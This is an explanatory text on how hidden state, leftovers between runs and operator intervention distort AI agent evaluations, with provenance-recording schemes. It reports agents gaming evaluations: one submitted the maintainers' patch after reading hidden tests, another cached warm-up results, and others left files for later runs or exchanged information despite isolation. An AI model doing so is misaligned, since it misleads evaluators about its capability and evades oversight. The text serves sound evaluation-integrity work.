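Hidden state is stored information that affects a run but is missing from the declared task inputs. For example, the repair file from yesterday's hotel run could give an agent an answer it would otherwise have to search the web for. People use the term for four different things, and each affects a score differently.

| Meaning | In the hotel task | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
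| Evaluator material within the agent's reach | The hidden tests sit in a folder that the agent can open | The capability claim |
| State carried over from earlier runs | Yesterday's repair is still in the workspace or in the agent's saved notes | The independence of runs, and also the capability claim if the leftovers help |
| State that the model's provider keeps | The provider stores reasoning that it does not return | The evaluator's view of the run |
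| The network's internal activations | The numbers the model computes as it reads the bug report | Only the evaluator's view |

### Test labels that the agent could read

Shao and colleagues found that 8 of AutoLab's 36 tasks let the agent see files or settings that the benchmark should have withheld. One of these tasks uses Connect-3, a simpler relative of Connect Four. The agent must train the smallest neural network that reaches a required accuracy on positions set aside for the final test.

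The script that builds the environment saved the test positions and their labels (the correct answers) in the agent's container. The scorer runs the agent's prediction program on those positions and compares the output with the labels. A program that looked up the labels could therefore get perfect accuracy without any network, and having no network would also earn the best possible mark for size.

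The retained record shows that the agent could have read the labels, but not that it used them, so Shao and colleagues report the exposure without calling the score misleading. To find out whether the agent used the labels, an investigator could check whether the submitted program refers to the label file, then run the program on newly generated positions. A trained network should score about as well as before, but the score would drop if the program relied on the saved labels.

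The record is clearer for two other tasks. In AutoLab's hash-join task, where the agent writes code to match rows from two tables, the environment contained the expected number of matches and a checksum of the result. The agent didn't read either value and wrote code that actually performed the join. In a SWE-bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the container held the maintainers' corrected code and the hidden tests. The agent ran those tests, compared its files with the corrected ones and submitted the maintainers' patch.

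Other benchmarks besides AutoLab have this kind of exposure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) lists five benchmarks, including WebArena and Terminal-Bench, that leave reference answers where the agent can reach them. Answers can also be exposed outside files. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors and left correct answers in the processor's memory.

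The fix for Connect-3 is to generate the test positions in a separate scoring step, so that they are never in the agent's container. A benchmark can also be set to stop before the agent starts if isolation fails. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve agents, keeps the evaluator's code out of the agent's workspace. It also scans the edited task specification before the agent receives it and aborts the run if any marker of hidden material remains.

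### Results saved during a warm-up

Stored results can also distort a score within a single run. Shao and colleagues constructed an example from MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, in which the agent writes a routine and the score depends on the routine's speed. The harness runs the routine three times as a warm-up, then times it on the same inputs. Warm-ups are common in timing tests because a program's first run is often slow for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

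In the constructed case, the agent's code saved its results during the warm-up, so the measured phase only looked them up and took about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results for reuse is ordinary programming practice, and the code broke no explicit rule. The score is still misleading, because it should measure the algorithm's speed and the algorithm never ran during the measured phase.

Shao and colleagues classify this as a fault in the evaluation pipeline, not as hidden state. Both descriptions fit because the timing procedure created the opportunity and the stored results changed the score. The researchers built the case to test their audit method, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. AutoLab's radix-sort task offered a similar opportunity by timing five trials on the same 50 million numbers, but the agent wrote a genuine sort.

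An evaluator can fix the problem by clearing saved state after the warm-up or by using new inputs for the measured phase. New inputs seem safer, because clearing the state works only if the evaluator knows everywhere the code might have saved it.

### What the provider keeps and what the network computes

An evaluator can inspect the agent's machine but usually not the model provider's servers. Anthropic defines a transcript for its own API as all the calls to the API and all the responses it returned. Such a transcript leaves out any information the provider holds but doesn't return. For example, a provider may summarise a long conversation before the model continues, or keep some of the model's reasoning private.

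Features like these can change a score substantially, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. They mainly limit what the evaluator can see, and don't bring in an answer from outside the run. For example, if the model recognises the hotel bug from its training data but notes this only in reasoning that the provider withholds, the evaluator loses the only hint of memorisation that the transcript might have contained.

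Hidden state is a more serious problem when the provider carries notes from one conversation into the next, because one run can then affect another. An evaluator who wants independent runs has to turn that feature off.

Machine-learning researchers also use "hidden state" to mean a network's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model predicts the next token. Activations are part of how the model works and are not in themselves an illicit source. They depend on the model's weights, which training has fixed, and on its input. If the activations encode the hotel repair before the agent has opened a file, the repair came from the prompt or from training, so the investigator should look there.

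The evaluator of a commercial model usually can't see its activations, which are difficult to interpret even with full access. This limits what the evaluator can learn about how the model passed a test, but it doesn't make the pass suspect, just as an exam result isn't suspect because the examiner can't see what happens in the candidate's brain.

### Runs that change other runs

State left over from an earlier run can raise a later score, as when Claude learned from the version history of previous trials. It can also lower the score, for instance if an earlier agent broke a setting that the next agent needs.

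Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) showed in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that one run can affect the next even when each run starts by resetting what it needs. They replayed fixed sequences of tool calls without a model, so the agent's behaviour couldn't vary. Run A sent a shared service a request to change a stored value, and the run ended before the change took effect. Run B then set that value to what it needed, but A's delayed change overwrote it and B failed.

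This happened in all 150 pairs of runs with a delay. It did not happen in the 50 pairs without one, because B replaced A's finished change. The interference disappeared when each run stored its value separately, and also when the evaluator waited for A's operation to finish, restored the value and checked it before starting B. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays and the shared service themselves, so 150 out of 200 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

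Real agents have affected one another too. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a report from the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used. METR, an evaluation organisation, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged information. Resetting machines between runs can't prevent contact between agents running at the same time.

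### Why error bars need independent runs

The usual error bars assume that runs are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another beyond what the agent's overall pass rate already tells you. If an agent passes 50 out of 100 independent runs, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from 40% to 60%. More runs narrow the interval because lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel out, but they cancel less when runs share state. If ten runs use the same machine, a helpful leftover file on it may benefit all ten.

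Suppose the 100 runs fall into ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs in the same group. At an overall pass rate of 50%, this means that a run has a 75% chance of passing if another run in its group passed, and a 25% chance if that run failed. For equal groups, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (group size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

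The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 5.5, from 5 points to about 11.7. The interval widens to about 27% to 73%, and the 100 runs provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, each group would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, and the standard error would be 15.8 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for estimating the standard error from how scores vary within and between groups, so an evaluator doesn't have to guess the correlation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, instead draws many random samples of whole groups and measures how much the average varies across them. Ten groups is still a small sample, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals can fail for small sets of grouped questions even when adjusted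 for the grouping.

Correlated results within a group of runs do not prove that information passed between them. Repeated attempts at one task have similar results partly because some tasks are harder than others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends averaging the attempts at each task before calculating the uncertainty. Runs may also fail together because their machines have too little memory. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

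Wider error bars don't correct a biased score. If leftover repairs raised the pass rate from 40% to 50%, the wider interval would still be centred on 50%.

Dependence between attempts can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. τ-bench reports the probability that an agent passes all of several independent attempts. An agent that passes 75% of the time should pass all three independent attempts about 42% of the time. If a shared file made the three attempts succeed or fail together, the figure would be 75%, even though the pass rate on each attempt was the same.

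### Checking for leftovers

The simplest protection against hidden state is a fresh environment for every run. Evaluators often reuse environments because building them takes time, but this is risky if they don't know what the reset clears. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tests whether profession-specific prompts help agents with scientific tasks, describes a hosting service that cleared only the working directory when it reused a container, so installed packages and temporary files remained. The researchers found no sign that an agent had read another run's results, but a later agent could have saved time on installation, which could matter because each job had a 35-minute limit. The researchers had no log of which jobs shared a container, so they couldn't compare those jobs with the rest.

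Agents can come to depend on leftover software or files without anyone noticing. *BenchMeUp* (2026) uses agents to build software benchmarks, then replays their scripts in a fresh container. In 108 of 198 tasks, at least one stage that had worked for the agent failed in the replay. The most common cause was a build that needed software or files present only in the agent's container.

A reset also needs checking. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten evaluation protocols. Eight explicitly described resetting state or deliberately keeping it, but only three gave explicit evidence for counting runs separately. The others typically described a reset without fully stating what it covered or how anyone verified it. One reviewer coded the documents, and the protocols may have unpublished safeguards.

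To check a reset, the evaluator can take a snapshot of the environment before the agent's first step, another after the run and a third after the reset. The third should match the original clean environment. A snapshot might list every file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. It should also list the installed packages, running processes and entries in any shared database. For the hotel task, the first snapshot would show yesterday's repair, and the second would show what today's agent left behind.

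Snapshots cover only the places the evaluator thinks to inspect, and they can miss an operation that hasn't finished. Casheekar and Tangirala propose keeping a separate record of unfinished operations and lasting resources, each with an identifier so that the evaluator can check what happened to it. They caution that an empty record does not prove that nothing remains.

Changing the task order can expose connections that a snapshot misses. In the replay experiment, running B before A removed the interference from all 200 pairs. Real evaluations should randomise the order, because a fixed order makes it hard to separate the effects of leftover state from differences in task difficulty. If the hotel task always comes last and agents always pass it, the task may be easy or earlier runs may have helped.

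If the tasks run in random order, the evaluator can compare the first run on each fresh machine with later runs. Suppose 200 machines each run two tasks, and the agents pass 50% of the first runs and 62% of the second. If the runs are otherwise independent, the standard error of the 12-point gap is about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten machines, the standard error for the first runs alone would be nearly 16 points, and the comparison could easily miss a large effect.

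A small gap between first and later runs, such as 3 percentage points, could be ordinary variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified that scores from a single attempt at each task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which attempt was used.

Evaluators who run agents in parallel can compare the results with those from running them one at a time. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents introduce security flaws, found identical verdicts in all 156 matched cases. This is good evidence that running in parallel didn't change the verdicts there, but the comparison would miss anything that affected both kinds of run equally. Comparing first runs with later ones has the same weakness, and would not have revealed the Connect-3 labels, because the build script put them in the container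 before any agent started.

### When the claim is about a learning system

Clearing an agent's memory between runs would be a mistake if the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent learns from experience. For example, a company might buy an agent that keeps notes on every bug it repairs. If the agent solves the hotel task because last week's notes on a car-hire library mention clock changes, it is doing what the company bought it to do.

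When persistence is part of the task, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating the whole connected sequence of runs as one observation. An agent that works through 100 tasks with one growing memory therefore provides one observation, not 100 independent ones. To estimate how reliably the agent learns, the evaluator needs several sequences that start from the same initial memory, preferably with the tasks in different orders.

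Another approach is to let the agent learn first, then freeze it before testing. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents that revise their own harnesses. It freezes the current agent and the proposed revision, then gives both the same evaluation tasks, using an independent set of fresh runs for each. The revision keeps what it learned earlier, but nothing that happens in one test run can affect another.

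The evaluator also has to declare which state may persist. *Embodied Playground* (2026), a robotics benchmark, lets an agent remember what it has observed within an episode but clears its memory, workspace and caches between episodes. If an experiment allows several attempts, the evaluator must declare this and retain every attempt. The evaluator should keep these conditions the same for all agents being compared. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) requires fixed or matched external environments, such as search results, for comparing models. It allows live environments in tests of a whole agent system if the conclusions are limited to those conditions.

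An agent that is allowed to keep memory between sessions should still have no access to the benchmark's answers. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests how software agents manage memory across several sessions, so they are meant to carry information forward, but the hidden tests and reference solutions stay outside the agent's container. Its developers added this isolation after an audit invalidated their first run, which lacked it, and they do not use that run's results as positive evidence.

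## Operator intervention

Operator intervention is anything a person does that affects the result, from giving a hint during a run to choosing which run to report. Resetting the machine between runs does not prevent it. In the hotel task, the engineer's remark about the clocks would help the agent just as much on a fresh machine.

### Before, during and after the run

The table sorts what people contribute by when they do it, with invented examples.

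| When | What the person does | In the hotel task |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Chooses the problem | Picks a bug of a kind that the agent usually fixes |
| Before | Breaks the problem down | Asks for a script that prints the hours in each stay, then for a repair |
| Before | Supplies unpublished findings | Uploads her own notes on the fault |
| During | Gives a hint | Mentions the clocks |
| During | Corrects a mistake | Tells the agent that the invoice template is fine |
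| During | Restarts the run | Stops the agent after twenty wasted steps and starts it again |
| During | Approves an action | Allows the agent to run a script |
| After | Chooses among runs | Submits the one patch in five that passes |
| After | Repairs the answer | Renames a function so that the hidden tests can call it |
| After | Decides what to report | Publishes this result and leaves out the tasks that failed |

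A transcript is most useful for identifying what the operator contributed during a run. Help given before the run may appear only in the prompt or the uploaded files (a hint in the benchmark's standard prompt counts as prompt leakage instead). The transcript doesn't show choices made after the run. If the engineer ran the agent five times and submitted the only patch that passed, the transcript of that run would look the same as if she had run the agent once.

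Work after the run can also be hard to classify. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that human researchers turned the model's outputs into papers. That may have been only editing, but Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out in *From Formulation to Articulation* that rewriting a machine's argument can expose missing conditions and hidden assumptions. A researcher who fills such a gap has repaired the proof, and the published version no longer shows what the model could do alone.

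### Approving an action and supplying an idea

Many harnesses make the agent ask permission before it does something risky. If the engineer lets the agent run its script, she affects the result, because the agent might have stopped if she hadn't, but the diagnosis is still the agent's own. If she mentions the clocks, she has supplied most of the diagnosis.

As with leaked prompt text, the test is whether someone who knew nothing about the bug could have given the same reply. A colleague from the security team could have approved the script after checking that it was harmless, but would have had no reason to mention the clocks.

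An engineer who only approves or rejects an agent's proposals can still help it find the answer. If the agent proposes four possible causes of a bug, one at a time, and she rejects the first three because she knows they are wrong, she has led it to the answer by elimination, even though she typed only "no". She also uses what she knows if she restarts a run because she can see that the agent is working in the wrong file. A rule that restarts every run after 30 minutes without progress gives the agent no information about the bug.

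In research projects, people often both approve an agent's work and guide it. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a researcher approves the agent's plan and lets it work for hours or days, but also reads its reports and adjusts its priorities along the way. Tian and Narayanan describe a project of this kind on the deletion channel, a model of communication in which some of the transmitted bits disappear. The researcher posed the question and steered the agents, but said that he did not fully understand the resulting proof, so he probably did not supply its technical core.

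In another of their cases, on codes for repairing stored data, GPT-6 Astra proposed one argument and "further prompting" produced another. The second argument is the model's if those prompts only told it to keep going, but much of the credit belongs to the researcher if they named the technique. The short description doesn't make clear which kind of prompt was used.

### One success in twenty attempts

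An operator can produce an impressive result without telling the agent anything, simply by running it many times and reporting the best run. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and the operator runs it 20 times, the chance that the operator will have at least one success to show is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same calculation applies if the operator tries 20 different problems once each, with a 10% chance of success on each, and announces only the ones the agent solved.

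If the scorer is reliable, the selected patch does fix the hotel bug, and a library maintainer who needs one good patch may not care that 19 others failed. But the selected run can't show that the agent will probably fix the next bug, or that it can do so for the cost of one run.

If the scorer is unreliable, an operator who reports only the best run can report a success that the agent never achieved. Suppose an agent never solves the task, but the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of its attempts. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance of at least one false pass.

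Selection can also be a legitimate part of the product. An agent might make 20 attempts, test them with its own checks and submit the best one. The score is valid if the agent never sees the hidden tests and the developer states the cost of all 20 attempts. An operator who picks an attempt after seeing the benchmark scores has used information the agent was not supposed to have.

### Two Erdős problems or five

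Announcements of AI results in mathematics rarely give enough information for this calculation. For OpenAI's ten results, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems. OpenAI had not disclosed how many there were, what they cost or how much guidance people gave.

To supply the missing numbers, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and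 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human guidance.

Under these rules a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra reportedly solved five.

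| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of the cheapest success | Counts towards the 3% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

Astra has solved five of these problems, but it would be misleading to report that as a 7% success rate, because the count covers extra attempts made outside the benchmark run. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says twice that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score.

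Selection explains little of Astra's success on problems 74 and 126, since it solved them every time. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. This variety makes a lucky guess even less likely.

For the other three, the larger budgets mattered as well as the number of attempts, because every recorded solution cost at least $300. One success in three attempts is very weak evidence of how reliable the agent is. If the three attempts at problem 548 had been identical and independent, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

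More attempts do not always produce a result. Epoch AI ran Astra 172 times on 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five times each, and it solved none. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, about 17 successes would be expected.

In Problem 1, a decision made after the run changed the score. Astra disproved the conjecture during the benchmark run, but OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, which put the solution at $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. The correction seems right, and readers can check it against the figures in the paper. But it can't undo the mistake's effect on the budget tool during the run, which still showed about $140 left when Astra had actually spent $300. Astra might have paced its work differently with the correct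 figure.

The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), now gives a third number, the 17 of 68 conjectures that had been solved by 29 October 2026. This counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page lists benchmark runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outside solutions separately, so readers can tell that the 17 is not one model's score.

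### Who found the enzyme system

The Erdős attempts left good records of what the operators did. In a dispute over a biological discovery, such records were not public, so outsiders could establish little about the operators' role.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a series of regularly repeating DNA sequences. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, but nobody has yet shown what it does.

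Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* gives Anthropic's account. Its biologists told Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed the repeats. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

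But people contributed more than the request. They gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and they did the laboratory work. In one experiment, described in Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they put the repeats into bacteria and confirmed that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them.

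The reports differ on an earlier step, in which somebody found the same RNA in data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers. The Irish Times says Anthropic credited its AI with retrieving the data independently, while Perfil credits Anthropic's team with noticing the RNA.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery wasn't new. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and was a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that included them. He said his group had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same 2022 data, but had not published them.

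The group had also shared its findings with Claude. Mestre gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system, and colleagues uploaded further details. The New York Times, which originally published the Irish Times article, reviewed messages, figures and records of his conversations, which seemed to show extensive use of Claude in the research. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, but he said that "coincidences happen" and that he couldn't be sure.

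Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed only to have discovered the repeats beside it.

If Mestre's dates are right, his group found the system first, but Claude could still have found it independently. Mestre thinks whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or his work guided it there is a more important question than who was first.

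The public evidence is thin. It shows that Mestre put relevant findings into Claude, but it doesn't show that they reached the agents that did the search. Mestre doubts that the agents could have found such a rare system so quickly, but 950 agents working for 21 hours did as much work as one agent would do in more than two years of running continuously. The overlap with his analysis of the 2022 data is more suggestive, although researchers who wanted to know whether viruses make this RNA would naturally look for an existing experiment that had measured it.

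Different records would test the different explanations.

| Possible explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Claude learned of the system from Mestre's conversations in training | The model's training-data records and cut-off; the dates on which the group uploaded each finding |
| Anthropic's biologists already knew of the system and steered the search | The exact prompts, the five examples and any messages during the search; logs of who opened user conversations |
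| The agents found a public description | Their searches and the pages they opened; the text of the patent filing |
| An agent noticed the repeats in the DNA | The full transcript of that agent, up to its first mention of the repeats |

Anthropic has not published the exact prompts. They would be the easiest of these records to release, and they would show whether "high-level direction" included anything about repeats or viruses. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems, so the biologists could also have learned about them by ordinary means, though there is no public evidence that they did.

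The transcripts alone can't rule out that the model had learned about the repeats in training, but the upload dates might. If the group uploaded its findings only after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned about the repeats from those uploads. A list of Anthropic's other searches would also help to interpret the result, because one striking find means less if it took fifty searches than if it came from the first.

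### What a count of interventions leaves out

OpenAI said in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful research tasks in the range of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A claim that an agent completed a day's research therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that it worked alone.

The figure is hard to use for anything more precise. A count would treat permission to use more computing time the same as the idea that made the experiment work. It also covers only the tasks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often people intervened and the agent still failed. Someone would have to repeat a task without the intervention to know whether the task needed it.

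### Schemes for disclosing who did what

Researchers have proposed several ways to describe the division of work. The simplest assign a system or a project to a category. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes four classes of system:

- An AI scientific assistant supports research under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and carries out computational research in several steps.
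- A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined field.
- An AI Scientist combines the whole cycle, from forming hypotheses to revising them after experiments, with a stated degree of autonomy.

These classes describe what a system can do, which may differ from what it did for a particular result. For example, an AI Scientist can also work on a hypothesis that a person gave it.

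Zimmer and colleagues classify how a researcher works with AI, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, consultant | Answers particular questions | Asks and evaluates |
| 2, typist | Writes code and text but doesn't run it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
| 3, collaborator | Carries out a task and improves on the results | Reviews each output and sets the next task |
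| 4, research associate | Runs a series of experiments under a research plan | Steers and audits |

Tian and Narayanan propose rating each stage of research in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression) separately. Their categories cover who formulated the problem, how the AI took part in solving it, who checked the reasoning, how the computations were checked, and who wrote the explanation. The ratings for the solution stage distinguish between a direct prompt, an extended exchange with a person, and an automated search or team of agents.

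People had formulated the problem in all 24 results classified under this scheme. For 11 of them, the public account lacked the detail needed to establish how the AI had taken part in the solution. Even modest disclosure would therefore give readers information they often can't get now.

### Testing a scheme on a decisive human step

A good test for any of these schemes is a result in which a person supplied the step that made the rest possible. One of Tian and Narayanan's cases fits. The mathematicians Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos proved an inequality about noisy signals by first showing that it follows from a simpler inequality in three numbers. GPT models then contributed substantially to the proof of the simpler inequality, in long discussions with the mathematicians. The description of the case credits the models only with help on this later part, so the mathematicians apparently did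 the first step themselves.

On Zimmer and colleagues' scale, the discussions resemble level 1, and the use of a coding agent to write formal proofs under supervision resembles level 3. Neither level indicates that the authors found the reduction.

The stage ratings do better on some points, since they record that people wrote the paper and that Lean checked the proof. In another case, a researcher named Wu guided GPT-5.6 Sol in conversation, the model discovered the proof, and Wu then simplified and rewrote it. Both results get the same ratings for formulation (human), solution (interactive) and writing (human), and differ only in how people or software checked the work. From the ratings alone, a reader could not tell that the decisive step apparently came from the authors in the first case and from the model in Wu's.

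Tian and Narayanan seem aware of this limit. Alongside the ratings, they ask authors to describe the main components that AI helped to develop, such as a reduction, a lemma or a counterexample. They note that a short lemma may deserve prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. The scheme passes the test with that description added, but it does so because of the sentence about the reduction, and the ratings add little.

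They also reject using percentages to describe AI's contribution. A person might have put in 90% of the hours on a project, written 20% of the text and supplied the one idea the project depended on, so "50% AI" could mean many different things. Checking a result doesn't change its origin either, so a lemma supplied by a model is still the model's after a mathematician verifies it.

For questions about provenance, a single autonomy level seems inadequate because it averages over the steps and hides the one that mattered. One paper in Tian and Narayanan's survey contains a theorem that AI systems proved under high-level direction, and an extension for which its authors chose the constructions and directed the computations, so a single label for the whole paper would misdescribe one of these parts.

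Levels are still useful. Zimmer and colleagues designed theirs to help researchers decide how much of a task to hand over, and they say that one project can use several levels. A level is also quick to report. For a benchmark such as Epoch AI's, in which nobody guides any run, "autonomous" accurately describes each run, but the report must also give the number of attempts.

In *Recursive Reasoning Exploration*, Xie (2026) proposes replacing summary labels such as "AI-generated proof" with a shared record that lists a person's question, a model's lemma and another person's counterexample as separate entries. This takes more effort, and Tian and Narayanan concede that an extended conversation may be too tangled to divide up. An agent run is usually easier to divide because each message already has a sender and a position in the sequence.

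Suppose the hotel run with the engineer's hint took 60 steps. A good disclosure would be: "At step 20, while the agent was editing the invoice template, an engineer suggested that it think about the clocks. At step 21, the agent opened the function that counts nights." This is better than reporting only the share of steps the agent took, which was nearly all of them and might reasonably lead a reviewer to call the run highly autonomous.

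## What a provenance record must contain and how far it can be trusted

Nobody can check a disclosure like the one about the engineer and the clocks without the evidence behind it. A provenance record preserves that evidence by showing what went into a result, who or what did each step, and in which order. It must also link these facts so that an investigator can trace the score back to everything that might have affected it.

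### The W3C model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a standard way to describe such links. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a message. An activity, such as a model call or a test run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and may be a person, an organisation or running software. The engineer, the scorer and the AI agent are all agents in this sense.

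The words "fixed aspects" matter for things that change. W3C notes that a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge. Likewise, the file that counts hotel nights needs separate entries for its versions before and after the repair, or the record can't show which one the agent read.

Four relations connect the entries:

- "Used" links an activity to an entity that it drew on. The test run used the patch.
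- "Was generated by" links an entity to the activity that produced it, as the patch is linked to the agent's editing.
- "Was associated with" links an activity to an agent that had a role in it, as the test run is linked to the scorer.
- "Acted on behalf of" links an agent to another agent that gave it authority and keeps some of the responsibility. The AI agent acted on behalf of the company that ran the evaluation.

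In this model, an entity can't affect an activity before the activity starts using it, so reliable timestamps can rule out an explanation. If the agent finished its repair at 14:35, a message the engineer sent at 14:40 can't have helped.

Using something to produce a result does not mean that the result derives from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint while producing a painting but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. This is a particular problem with language models because the harness sends the conversation so far with each call. Every later call therefore uses the engineer's remark, whether or not the remark made any difference.

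### Prompts, model calls and people

PROV covers any kind of object, so it has no special categories for prompts or models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats a model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. A tool call is another activity, linked to the AI agent and to the model calls that led to it. The record also includes the model's provider and settings, and the machine that ran each task. Machine details would have helped the *Scientific Agents* researchers, who had no log of which jobs had shared a container.

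The scheme can describe any workflow that includes AI agents. Souza and colleagues' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of the available control settings, an analysis program scores each setting, and a GPT-4o agent chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so an early mistake could spoil the rest of the object. An engineer who notices a strange decision can follow the links back to the exact prompt and the sensor data, then forward to the layers that decision affected. An investigator could search backward in the same way to find a solution that someone had put in a benchmark prompt.

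The evidence that this works is preliminary. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. Their software recorded only the AI agent's name and identifier, although the scheme can store the versions and settings of the agent's tools. A benchmark would need those details because its scores depend on the harness.

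Records of this kind also leave out much of what the person did. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compares PROV-AGENT with OpenTelemetry GenAI, a shared format for logging model calls. Both cover prompts, responses and model details, but not the situation that led a person to write to the AI, what the person thought of the response, or what the person did next.

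Taufer and colleagues studied the effect of this gap in a university programming course, where 35 students did four assignments each. In 37 of the 140 combinations of student and assignment, the student had been given an AI assistant and never used it. The assistant's log was equally empty for all of them. The students' own notebooks, which showed what code they had run, suggested that some had managed without help and others had got stuck and not asked for any. (The researchers counted code that ran without an error as a success, so some of the successful students may have had wrong answers.)

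In that course the AI helped people with their work. In an agent evaluation a person may help the AI instead, but the same information is missing. The hotel transcript contains the engineer's remark about the clocks but doesn't show whether she had just read the maintainers' repair, recognised the fault from experience or made a lucky guess. To find out, the evaluator would need to log what she had open when she sent the message and any files she changed afterwards. Recording this much need not be slow, since the software that Taufer and colleagues built added less than 25 milliseconds to each request.

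### The hotel run as linked entries

Here is a shortened record of the run with the engineer's hint. A full record would have a separate entry for every step. "Attributed to", another PROV relation, links an entity directly to whoever produced it.

| Entry | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task instruction | Entity | Attributed to the benchmark's builder |
| 2. Workspace at the start | Entity | Generated by the set-up script |
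| 3. Remark about the clocks, step 20 | Entity | Attributed to the engineer |
| 4. Model call, step 21 | Activity | Used 1 and 3; associated with the AI agent |
| 5. Request to open the function that counts nights | Entity | Generated by 4 |
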